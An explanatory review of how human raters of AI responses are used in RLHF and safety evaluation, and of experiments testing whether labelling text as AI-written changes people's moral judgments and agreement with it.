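# Does Knowing a Response Is AI-Generated Change Human Raters' Moral Judgments in Preference Data?

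## How human ratings of AI responses are collected and used

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, annotators or labellers, to judge what the chatbots write. A rater reads a response and records whether it is better than another one, or how good or harmful it is. Developers use the ratings to train systems, to measure how badly a system can fail, and to compare systems on safety. Much of this work involves moral judgment. For example, a rater may have to decide whether advice to a widow is callous, or whether an answer would help somebody hurt a neighbour. Raters usually know that a machine wrote what they are reading. If that knowledge changes their moral judgments, it also affects the systems those judgments shape.

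### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a mother whose daughter has seemed withdrawn for weeks asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to read the girl's private messages. A rater reads two responses side by side. Response A recommends talking to the girl first and calls secretly reading her messages a breach of trust. Response B lists signs of danger that would justify looking. The rater picks A.

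A pairwise preference is a choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. Paid contractors make thousands of these choices, and some ordinary users make them too. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce a screenshot in which ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two answers, and they presume that the choice will help train a later model.

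Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs from OpenAI's models for each prompt. Each ranking produced many pairwise preferences, from six for four outputs to 36 for nine.

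The team used the rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They fitted it so that the difference between two responses' scores gives the odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other. In the last step, the chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

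The reward model generalizes from the rater's choice of A in the daughter example to questions the rater never saw. But its training data contain only the texts and the rater's choice, not the reasons for it. If raters marked down stern moral judgments because they thought a machine should not make them, the reward model would learn only to give such judgments low scores.

Human ratings are also noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes training an early Anthropic assistant on similar choices, reports about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and the company's researchers. The same person's choices can change too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and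 chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often form an opinion on the spot from cues in the task rather than reporting a settled preference. When they filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Being told who wrote the text could well be one of the cues raters use.

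### Scores on a fixed scale

Developers use absolute ratings, which score one response on a fixed scale, because a choice between two responses does not show whether either was good. OpenAI's labellers rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it gave harmful advice and whether it expressed a moral judgment. Rating on a scale is harder than choosing between two responses because the rater has to apply the same standard for what a 3 means to every item. OpenAI at first also asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text.

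Absolute ratings are common in red-teaming, where people try to make an AI system produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 US crowdworkers carry out 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. At each turn of the conversation, the attacker picked the more harmful of two responses, and the team used such choices to train a reward model for harmlessness. At the end, the attacker rated the whole attempt from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful").

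That last number measures how well the attacker thought the attack had worked, not how harmful the response was in absolute terms. An attacker who wanted a mild insult and got one could fairly give it a 4. The team also asked directly how harmful the responses were, but saw no clear signal in the answers. The success ratings were not very reliable either. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 transcripts, and their agreement with one another and with the attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Collapsing the five-point scale into yes or no raised it to 0.49.

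Safety benchmarks also use human grades. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that researchers give to every system they want to compare. AdvBench, for example, contains 520 harmful requests. A grader decides for each response whether the attack succeeded, and the result is the share of attacks that did.

Software now does much of this grading. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 51.3% used a classifier, 46.1% used a language model as judge and only 17.1% used human annotation, with many papers combining methods. Human grades are still used to check the automated graders. For this purpose, one of the researchers graded 1,040 responses by hand and found that attacks had succeeded in 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of another's. Eight automated graders gave figures between 1.9% and 7.7% for the same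 responses. The person who grades by hand in a study like this knows that a model wrote every response, and any skew in the human grades would affect which automated grader appears accurate.

### What raters learn about the author

The published instructions from three early pipelines show how much their raters knew. These pipelines are now out of date, but later projects built on them.

OpenAI was the least direct about who or what wrote the responses. In its instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT, it told labellers they would see "several text outputs, intended to help the user with their task", without saying where the outputs came from. Later in the instructions, it referred to "model outputs" and told labellers to decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. For a separate toxicity test, it said more directly that it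 wanted to evaluate "how good our AI models are" at producing inoffensive text. OpenAI revised its instructions during the project, so the labellers who produced the training data may have read somewhat different wording.

Raters in Anthropic's task knew they were judging an AI. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with the assistant and choose between its replies as they went. In one worked example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and a sample reply passes on tips from "my son Cody", supposedly an expert on animals from life on the family farm. Bai and colleagues marked this reply as misleading and dishonest, and reminded raters that "you're talking to an AI assistant", which has no pets and no son. The same reply might have been excellent from a real farmer, so raters needed to know who the author was to apply the standard of honesty.

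Ganguli and colleagues told their red-teamers to "make the AI behave badly", so the red-teamers knew they were talking to an AI. They did not know which model it was, and only some of the models had safety training. This is a form of blinding, in which researchers withhold the source of a text from the person rating it, but here it hid only which AI wrote the text. The reviewers who reread the transcripts judged how far the red-teamer had made the "AI assistant say something bad".

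More recent tasks also tell annotators that the responses come from AI. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) asked crowdworkers to help "rate an AI model's responses to instructions" and warned them that AI responses are often repetitive. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released 40,476 comparisons of responses from 17 language models, with three to five annotators for each pair. Its guidelines call the author "the assistant" and tell annotators to set aside requests that require abilities "the models that generated responses" may lack. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) used a smaller evaluation on Amazon's crowdwork platform, which mentioned "two AI-generated answers" in its opening line.

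These examples suggest that practice on authorship has barely changed since 2022, although other practices have changed considerably. Bai and colleagues left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the crowdworkers' intuition, whereas Wang and colleagues wrote long, ranked criteria and recruited specialists for science and code. Wang and colleagues also excluded requests for unsafe or unethical content, so their data probably contain few of the morally loaded cases where a rater's view of the author would matter most. Some developers no longer use human raters for this step. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, built preference data for small models entirely from the scores of automated evaluators.

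Some comparisons include human writing. Bai and colleagues let some of their workers edit a response, and stored the edited text as preferable to the original. They also had crowdworkers rank responses by hired writers against those of their models. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) paired an AI answer with a real user's answer in every comparison. The researchers did not tell their 100 annotators which was which, but asked them to guess which one looked more human, so the annotators were still thinking about authorship.

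### Labelling tasks and experiments

A rater in an ordinary labelling task compares AI text with more AI text and generally knows it. Most experiments on the effect of authorship instead attach a source label (a statement of who wrote the text, which may be true or false) to a passage and test whether people rate it differently when it is labelled "AI" than when it is labelled "human". In a recent example, *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged the reasoning in online comments that were labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a human with AI assistance, or that had no label. When asked which sources they preferred, participants favoured the labels that mentioned a human and overwhelmingly put the unlabelled comments last.

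An experiment like this measures the effect of changing the stated author of the same text from "human" to "AI". Labelling teams do not normally make that change. They could stop mentioning the author, but the effect of doing so is hard to predict from the experiments. Raters who have signed up to evaluate a chatbot may assume an AI wrote the responses even if they aren't told. Raters may also respond differently because of how often they see AI text. A participant who sees an AI label once in a short survey may react to it, while a contractor on the five-hundredth pair of the week may have stopped noticing. Long exposure could instead make contractors impatient with the habits of AI prose.

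A labelling team could easily run a direct test with its ordinary response pairs. It would tell a random half of its raters that an AI wrote both responses, tell the other half nothing about authorship, and compare the two groups' choices. Recent work on preference data appears to include no published study of this kind, although an older or in-house one may well exist.

The closest design is in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Wu secretly swapped the preferences that participants had just expressed, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests that people hold some of these preferences loosely, but not that disclosing a response's author would change them. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models and found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of them halved the reward signal, while the standard measure of accuracy hardly changed. A consistent bias against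 AI authors differs from this corruption, but if it altered a similar share of choices, it might also escape routine checks.

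## Actual, stated and believed authorship

Suppose GPT-4 writes a paragraph arguing that a nurse should not lie to a dying man about his son. A researcher shows it to a rater under the heading "Written by a hospital chaplain". The rater notices how tidy the sentences are and concludes that a chatbot wrote them. The paragraph's actual source is GPT-4, and its source label names a chaplain. Its believed source, meaning whoever the rater thinks wrote it, is a chatbot.

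In ordinary labelling work, the actual, stated and believed sources of a response are usually the same. Experimenters separate them because each can affect ratings differently. The actual source affects ratings through the text, since a chatbot may write more fluently than a student or hedge more. The stated source, given by a label, can only change how the rater interprets the text. The believed source depends partly on the label, but also on the text (a typo suggests a person) and perhaps on whether the rater likes what the text says.

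To find out whether raters hold an AI's words to a different standard, researchers need to measure the label effect, the change in ratings caused by changing only the source label on identical text. Some of the best-known experiments on AI moral reasoning do not measure this effect, because they compare different texts or sort texts by raters' guesses about who wrote them.

### Designs that separate the text from the label

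| Design | What differs between the things compared | What a gap in ratings means |
|---|---|---|
| Blind rating | The text; raters see no label | Raters prefer one set of texts |
| True labels | The text and the label together | A text effect, a label effect or both |
| Swapped labels | Only the label, which is false for some raters | A label effect |
| Guessing the source | The rater's own guess | Guesses and ratings go together, for whatever reason |

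Festor, Snels and Kleinberg combined several of these designs in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026). They used short pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, 50 by people and 50 by GPT-4, and picked the ones that earlier readers had found most human. Each participant rated five of them on a scale from 1 to 5. About a third of the participants were told that people had written the advice, a third that an AI had, and a third nothing about the author. Because each label appeared on both kinds of text, the team could estimate the effects of the text and the label separately.

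In their first experiment, participants' satisfaction with unlabelled advice averaged 4.08 for GPT-4's texts and 3.60 for the human ones, a lead of 0.48 for the AI. When both were truthfully labelled, the averages were 3.91 and 3.64, and the lead was 0.27. A researcher who had only the ratings of truthfully labelled texts could not have told whether 0.27 reflected a small difference in quality or a larger one partly offset by the label.

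The label effect in that experiment fell short of the team's threshold for significance, but 31% of participants could not recall the authorship given in the instructions. In a second experiment, the team repeated the label on every page, with an icon of a person or a robot. Participants again preferred GPT-4's advice, by 4.05 to 3.46, but they also rated advice labelled human higher than advice labelled AI, by 3.91 to 3.60. The effect of the text was nearly twice as large as the opposing effect of the label.

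Festor and colleagues excluded the people who failed the recall check. This is common practice, but it can undo some of the randomisation, because people who forget a label may differ from people who remember it. In the first experiment, the exclusions left 268 people with the AI label, 218 with the human label and only 155 with no label. A safer method is to keep everyone in the analysis and adjust for the share who noticed the label. If an AI label lowers the average rating by 0.2 and two thirds of raters noticed it, the drop among those who noticed is 0.3, provided the label didn't affect the other raters.

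Labels can also be swapped in pairwise comparisons. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had human and AI evaluators choose between literary texts, once with true labels and once with the labels exchanged. In about 96% of cases where an evaluator's choice flipped, at least one of the stated reasons flipped too. Most of the reasons that flipped did so in favour of the text labelled as human-written. Asking raters to explain their choices therefore might not reveal a label effect, since their reasons may also change with the label.

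Raters still form beliefs about who wrote a response when it has no label. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compared correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels. Readers rated the AI's advice 0.42 standard deviations higher under a non-AI label than under no label, while correct labels made little difference. One explanation is that readers recognised the AI's style without a label and were already marking it down.

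The effect of an AI label can also depend on the other texts in the task. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to an AI lowered readers' trust only when they believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. Raters of preference data seldom see such a mixture, so experiments that mix the two may overstate the label's effect in ordinary rating work.

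### GPT-4 against undergraduates, rated blind

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known blind test of AI moral reasoning. In the original Moral Turing Test, a judge tries to tell a machine's moral discourse from a person's. The philosophers who proposed it also proposed a comparative version, in which the judge says whose answers are morally better, because a judge might recognize a machine by its answers being better than a person's. Aharoni and colleagues ran both versions on the same participants, starting with the comparison.

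The researchers described ten misdeeds. Five were moral offences, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five broke conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or was not wrong, and two trained raters picked the best answer for each act. GPT-4 answered the same questions, with a limit of 600 characters, and the researchers kept its first answer every time. They corrected the grammar in both sets and removed phrases like "In my opinion", which opened nearly all of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's answers were still longer, averaging 405 characters against 324 for the students' answers.

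The final sample was 286 US adults, drawn to match the population on age, gender and ethnicity. They saw each pair side by side without labels and answered ten questions about it, such as which author was more virtuous and which response they agreed with more. They could choose either response or neither. Out of ten pairs, the average participant chose GPT-4 as more intelligent about three more times than the student. GPT-4's lead was 2.4 pairs on rationality, 2.1 on agreement, 1.5 on trustworthiness and between 1.1 and 1.2 on fairness, virtue and being a better person. There was no reliable difference on compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4's overall lead was larger for moral offences than for breaches of convention.

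The team waited until then to ask who had written the responses. They offered high school students, undergraduates, philosophy graduate students or "some other source" as options, and left out computers to avoid suggesting the idea. Seven people (2.5%) said that some of the answers came from an AI, while 153 chose undergraduates. A few others may have briefly suspected an AI without reporting it. The participants also had little recent experience of chatbots, and people who now read AI text every day would probably suspect an AI sooner.

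Finally, the team revealed that a computer had written one response in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Now 80.1% of them were right more than half the time, and the median participant got seven of the ten pairs right. Accuracy ranged from 58% for an act of arson to 82% for trying on a shirt in a shop. When asked how the responses differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. These explanations came after the reveal, so they may not describe the cues people used. But readers who suspect nothing can evidently detect AI writing fairly well once somebody raises the possibility, which limits what blinding can achieve.

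This experiment can't show whether raters are biased against AI, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they aren't. Nobody rated a passage while believing that an AI had written it. The quality ratings compare GPT-4's words with the students' words when nearly everybody thought humans had written both. The results would therefore have been the same whether an AI label would have raised or lowered GPT-4's scores.

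The same people did express doubts about AI when asked directly. Their average willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice was 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. That attitude could well produce a label effect, but to test this, the team would have needed new ratings of the passages under randomly assigned labels.

The comparison also depends on who the human authors were. GPT-4 outscored the best answers from an introductory class, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest comparing it with people trained in ethics. Still, the ratings show that a text effect in the AI's favour can be sizeable on moral questions. Any study that compares correctly labelled AI answers with correctly labelled human ones has to allow for this effect.

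### Agreement with texts that raters think are AI-written

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, come closer to the question, because their participants had the possibility of AI authorship in mind throughout. The texts were answers to 60 short scenarios widely used in moral psychology. Some had no moral content, such as whether to buy a computer now or wait for a promotion. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The "personal" dilemmas involved doing harm by hand, such as pushing somebody off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirty people answered every scenario with a yes or no and a written justification. Two models in the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and the more advanced davinci-003, each did the same 30 times.

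New participants then judged the answers. One group of 77 saw human answers mixed with davinci-002's, and another group of 76 saw human answers mixed with davinci-003's. Each participant read about 45 answers, knowing that only some were written by humans. For each answer, they said whether a person or an AI had written it, whether they agreed with the verdict and whether they agreed with the justification. They earned a small bonus for every correct guess about the source.

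Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time in the davinci-002 set and 71% in the davinci-003 set, where chance is 50%. Answers from davinci-003, the more advanced model, were if anything easier to spot. They were long, free of typos and rather pedantic, and they often opened by repeating the question ("it is not appropriate to..."). Participants tended to think a person had written an answer if it was short, misspelt or in the first person.

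Participants' agreement with an answer depended on both who actually wrote it and the type of scenario. They agreed more with human answers on non-moral questions, and their agreement did not differ significantly on impersonal dilemmas. On personal dilemmas they agreed more with AI answers, by about half a standard deviation, although the difference was significant only for davinci-003.

The results differed when the team sorted the same answers by who participants thought had written them. Participants agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI in all three kinds of scenario, by 0.67 standard deviations for non-moral questions, 0.31 for impersonal dilemmas and 0.50 for personal ones. Together, the two results suggest that people tended to prefer the AI's answers to the hardest dilemmas but attributed the answers they liked to humans.

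The main result for personal dilemmas, the most morally charged questions, came from the davinci-002 set, where the gap was 0.84 standard deviations. In the set from davinci-003, the better model, the gap was 0.11 standard deviations and not significant. The Bayes factor for that set, which compares how well the data fit a gap and no gap, was about six to one in favour of no gap.

This null result does not prove that participants had nothing against answers they took for an AI's, because a preference for the AI's text can mask such a penalty. Suppose half the answers are the AI's, participants guess the author correctly 71% of the time, and, whichever author they guess, they agree with the AI's answers 10 percentage points more often than with the human ones. Then 71% of the answers they call AI are the AI's, which adds 7.1 points to agreement in that group, while 29% of the answers they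 call human are the AI's, which adds 2.9 points. The difference would mask 4.2 points of any penalty. Some masking is likely, because Davinci-003 was both the easier model to detect and the one whose answers to personal dilemmas people clearly preferred. Comparing agreement by guessed author, separately for the AI's answers and the human answers, would remove it.

Garcia and colleagues also tried to make the AI's answers look human. They had davinci-003 rewrite davinci-002's justifications in one or two short sentences, with simple words and occasional spelling mistakes, using real human answers as examples. The rewritten texts no longer differed significantly from the human ones in length or typos. A further 77 participants found them harder to identify as AI-written, with accuracy on personal dilemmas below 60% but still above chance. The preference for the AI's answers to personal dilemmas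 disappeared. Participants still agreed less with answers they thought were AI-written. On personal dilemmas the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, not significantly smaller than before the rewriting.

The rewriting changed the texts as well as their apparent origin, so it doesn't isolate the effect of belief about authorship. Cutting a justification to 120 characters removes much of its reasoning, and that alone could explain why people stopped preferring the AI's answers. The gap between answers participants believed were the AI's and those they believed were human is harder to interpret. It persisted even though participants had lost most of the surface clues to authorship, and it is unclear what they based their guesses on.

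The team attributes the gap to group loyalty, with people favouring whatever they class as human over whatever they class as machine, and more strongly where values are at stake. They expect this part of their findings to carry over to newer models because it depends on how people sort authors into groups, not on how GPT-3.5 writes. That prediction holds only if people's belief about who wrote a response came first and lowered their agreement with it.

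### Does belief change agreement, or agreement change belief?

Participants in this experiment guessed who wrote a text and reported their agreement with it at about the same time. The experiment did not randomly assign their beliefs about authorship. A participant who found an argument cold or foolish might have concluded that a machine had written it.

In a hypothetical case, a rater reads 100 moral arguments and agrees with 50. Neither an argument's actual author nor its label affects whether the rater agrees. But the rater thinks AI is poor at moral reasoning, so they guess "AI" for 40% of the arguments they agree with and 60% of the rest.

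| | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Disagrees | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Share agreed with | 40% | 60% | 50% |

The label effect is zero, even though the rater agrees with 40% of the arguments they attribute to an AI and 60% of those they attribute to a person. A modest tendency to attribute bad arguments to AI is enough to produce this 20-point gap, which looks like a bias against AI.

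Medical researchers have long known this problem, because they often ask patients in blinded trials to guess which treatment they received. Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, studied a minor procedure on the lining of the womb that doctors hoped would help women conceive, but that made no difference to pregnancy rates. Some of the women guessed their treatment after three months, when they knew whether they were pregnant. Among those who had received a sham procedure, 5 of the 20 who guessed that theirs was real were pregnant, against 1 of the 39 who guessed that it was a sham. The numbers are small, but it is much more plausible that the pregnant women inferred that the treatment had worked than that believing they had been treated raised their chance of pregnancy almost tenfold.

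Patients sometimes describe this inference themselves. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, 20 of the 26 patients who correctly guessed that they were on a placebo gave their lack of improvement as a reason. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* notes that researchers have not resolved whether good outcomes reveal the treatment or knowing the treatment improves outcomes. For that reason, the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials stopped requiring a report on whether blinding had succeeded.

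The most detailed evidence on judgments about AI authorship comes from art and poetry. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 9,152 people sorted 50 pictures into human and AI work and then named a favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human it looked to everyone else and how often they answered "human". The link was just as strong when an AI had made the favourite. It was weaker among people with the highest opinion of AI art, at 16.6 points against 24.8 among those with the lowest. Because even admirers of AI art tended to credit their favourites to people, the idea that good art comes from human beings explains the link better than dislike of AI does.

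The same researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems and guessed the author of each only after rating it. They had rated the poems they later attributed to humans 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale than those they attributed to AI. Other participants in the experiment first read that either a named poet or an AI program had written the poems. Those told that a poet had written them gave ratings 0.81 points higher than those told that an AI program had.

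The second figure is a real label effect, though the poets' names inflate it, so reverse inference is unlikely to fully explain the poetry results. Chen and colleagues compare the two figures only for scale, and their closeness doesn't show that they measure the same thing. Asking for the rating first doesn't establish which judgment influences the other, since a reader may have formed a suspicion about authorship by the second line. Chen and colleagues think only an experiment that manipulates one of the two judgments can establish this.

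A third possibility is that something in the text causes both the guess and the disagreement. Garcia and colleagues found a good candidate in words about harms and benefits, such as "lives", "save" and "deaths". These words were associated with disagreement, and in the rewritten set similar words were associated with guesses of "AI". The models were no more inclined than people to sacrifice one person for several, and davinci-003 was less inclined to in personal dilemmas, so participants seem to have held a stereotype of AI as calculating. Someone who dislikes such calculations and associates them with computers will disagree with a text that contains them and attribute it to an AI, without either judgment influencing the other.

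A text's subject can also affect whether people think an AI wrote it. In *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*, Oliveira, Brands and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people across three studies how likely it was that an AI had written various impressions of somebody's behaviour. Participants thought an AI was less likely to have written remarks about a person's morality than remarks about competence, although in the largest study this held only for positive behaviour. All the texts within each study had the same true source. If raters expect machines to avoid moral judgment, the texts they attribute to AI will differ in content from those they attribute to humans, even before agreement is measured.

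The surface clues in the moral dilemmas offer a partial test. Length, typos and the first person all changed participants' guesses about the source. If those guesses in turn changed agreement, participants should have agreed slightly more with texts that contained typos. The team found no link between the clues and agreement, except for the first person in the rewritten set. They nevertheless conclude that style affects an answer's acceptability by changing guesses about its source. The lack of a link is weak evidence against that reading and in favour of reverse inference. If typos raised guesses of "human" by 20 points and believing in a human author raised agreement by 10, agreement would rise by only 2 points, too little for a study of this size to detect reliably. Typos might also lower agreement directly and cancel the gain.

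People's ratings of a text do not always vary with their guesses about who wrote it. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants judged health dialogues that were all AI-generated. Average credibility was 4.11 among those who thought an AI had written them, 4.18 among those who thought a person had, and 4.10 among the unsure. Perhaps sound health information doesn't suggest a human author to people the way a moving poem or a decent moral argument does.

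For GPT-3.5 texts, it is well documented that raters' agreement with a moral argument varies with whether they believe a human or an AI wrote it, but the cause is unknown. Disagreeing with an argument may lead raters to guess that an AI wrote it. An experiment could test this by keeping an argument's style constant and changing its conclusion, so that some raters read a verdict they share and others read one they reject. If the second group guessed "AI" more often, that would show that disagreement influences the guess. To test whether belief about authorship affects agreement, researchers have to assign the label at random, as Meincke and colleagues did in 2026 when they randomised disclosure.

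## How disclosure changes ratings of moral advice

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's moral advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law who answers readers' questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The questions range from infidelity to whether it is acceptable to move unattended beach gear. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell who had written each answer. This avoids the problem in Garcia and colleagues' experiment, where disliking an argument could have led people to guess that an AI wrote it.

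### GPT-4 against The Ethicist

The team chose 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had printed after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the model was unlikely to have seen Appiah's answers. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style, then asked for its own advice. In a pilot, 17 experts on ethics (mostly academics, with some clergy), 69 business students and 100 people recruited online judged the advice blind. Those who compared the two answers to a dilemma found GPT-4's more useful in 57% of cases, and those who rated single answers saw no reliable difference. The two sets of advice were therefore close in quality, which makes a small label effect easier to detect in people's choices.

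Dillion and colleagues (2025) had used the same column. Meincke and colleagues report that participants in that experiment rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness, also without knowing the source. Dillion and colleagues did not vary the source label, so their result, like that of Aharoni and colleagues, concerns only how people rated the text itself.

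The main experiment was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the team collected data. The final sample was 642 people recruited online. Each saw five of the 20 dilemmas in one of three conditions.

| What participants saw | What the team asked | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
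| The dilemma and both answers, with sources named | Which advice was more useful to the reader who wrote in | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both answers, with sources hidden | Which advice was more useful to the reader who wrote in | 53.7% |

Disclosure made participants less likely to choose the AI, by 6.9 percentage points (the gap between the last two rows). The odds of choosing the AI were 0.88 to 1 with sources named and 1.16 to 1 with sources hidden, or 1.32 times as high. Using a statistical model that also allows for some participants and some dilemmas favouring the AI more than others, the team estimated this odds ratio at 1.38, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.73. Hiding the source therefore did help the AI, but the true effect could be slight or fairly large.

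The larger increase, from 27.4% to 46.8%, is harder to interpret because the groups did different tasks. Participants who saw only the dilemma said whom they would rather consult, while the others compared two finished texts. Someone might prefer to consult a human expert and still find the AI's answer more useful after reading both. The team had expected people to warm to AI advice once they saw how good it was, but the difference in tasks could also explain the increase. The second and third groups also answered a question that differed from the registered wording, and the team accepts that this change may account for part of the increase. The change does not affect the comparison between named and hidden sources, because both groups answered the same question.

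In four of the 20 dilemmas, support for the AI fell once participants could read the answers. One was about beach gear and another about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. These four dilemmas were less emotional than the rest, and Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's answers were abstract.

The experiment also had only one attention check, which asked participants to add 3 and 2. The team had planned another after every dilemma, but a programming error kept those from appearing. Inattentive participants tend to miss the labels and answer more or less at random, which would normally shrink the gap between the groups. The missing checks are therefore more likely to have reduced the measured effect than to have created it.

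### Useful advice and acceptable advice

Participants who saw the answers also rated each one for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice averaged about 5.05 and Appiah's 4.94 when sources were hidden, compared with 4.90 and 5.18 when they were named. Disclosure moved Appiah from 0.11 points behind to 0.28 points ahead, a shift of 0.39 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The team treated this analysis as exploratory, but the result is consistent with participants' choices.

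Ratings of usefulness may not match judgments of moral acceptability. A participant could find Appiah's reply more useful because it gives the reader a plain instruction, and still think GPT-4's verdict was fairer to everyone involved. Advice from both sources averaged around 5 out of 7, so participants were mostly comparing decent answers. The experiment doesn't show whether disclosure makes people more or less willing to call advice wrong, or how it affects ratings of callous or dangerous advice. Its results apply best to raters choosing which of two acceptable responses is more helpful.

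Another difficulty is that the human label referred to the newspaper's expert, so some of the shift may reflect respect for experts. Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, avoided this problem by comparing ChatGPT with an ordinary person. They asked ChatGPT to advise a friend who found it hard to be authentic when dating, and showed its four-sentence answer to 527 people. About half read that ChatGPT had written it, and the others read, falsely, that another online worker had.

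The ChatGPT label lowered every rating on a seven-point scale. Effectiveness fell from 5.85 to 5.30, quality from 5.74 to 5.41 and authenticity from 5.78 to 5.02. This experiment compares an AI label directly with a human one, so its results should be compared with the 0.39-point shift in the gap between the two authors in The Ethicist experiment. The drops in quality (0.33) and effectiveness (0.55) are similar in size to that shift, so a label effect evidently does not require a distinguished human author. The label effect that Festor and colleagues found for break-up advice did not require one either.

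The task may partly explain the larger drop in authenticity. Osborne and Bailey point out that the friend's question contained the word "authentic", which may have drawn attention to that quality. They also used a single text on a question that is more personal than moral.

### Following moral advice

Other researchers have measured whether people follow moral advice, and they generally find that its stated source matters little. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) analysed 1,269 people's answers to the dilemma of whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save five lives. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from a "moral advisor". Only some participants saw an argument for the recommendation.

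| Stated source | Argument included | Would push after advice to push | Would push after advice not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice had a very large influence regardless of who had supposedly given it, and adding an argument did not increase that influence. The team found no significant differences among the four groups that received the same recommendation, and concludes that ChatGPT's influence was about the same as the moral advisor's.

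But those tests looked at each recommendation separately, not at the full difference between the two recommendations. That difference was smaller for ChatGPT than for the moral advisor, both with and without an argument. In the team's earlier experiment with the same dilemma, it was 38 points for ChatGPT and 55 for the moral advisor. ChatGPT may well have had slightly less influence. For any one recommendation, ChatGPT fell short by 1 to 9 points, and disclosure moved choices between GPT-4 and Appiah by 6.9 points, so the two experiments may agree better than their conclusions suggest.

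*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation from the University of Regensburg, gives stronger support to the view that the source doesn't matter. In the first of its four studies, Wolff gave 1,168 people, mostly students, a series of short dilemmas. ChatGPT wrote the advice, which Wolff attributed to either an AI or a moral expert, and a control group received no advice. Deontological advice, which tells people to keep to a moral rule even when breaking it would produce a better outcome, raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% under the AI label and 78% under the expert label. Utilitarian advice, which recommends whatever has the best overall outcome, made no reliable difference under either label.

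Wolff's three further studies covered everyday dilemmas, conflicting advice from an AI and a human, and people who had already made up their minds. AI and human advice again had similar effects.

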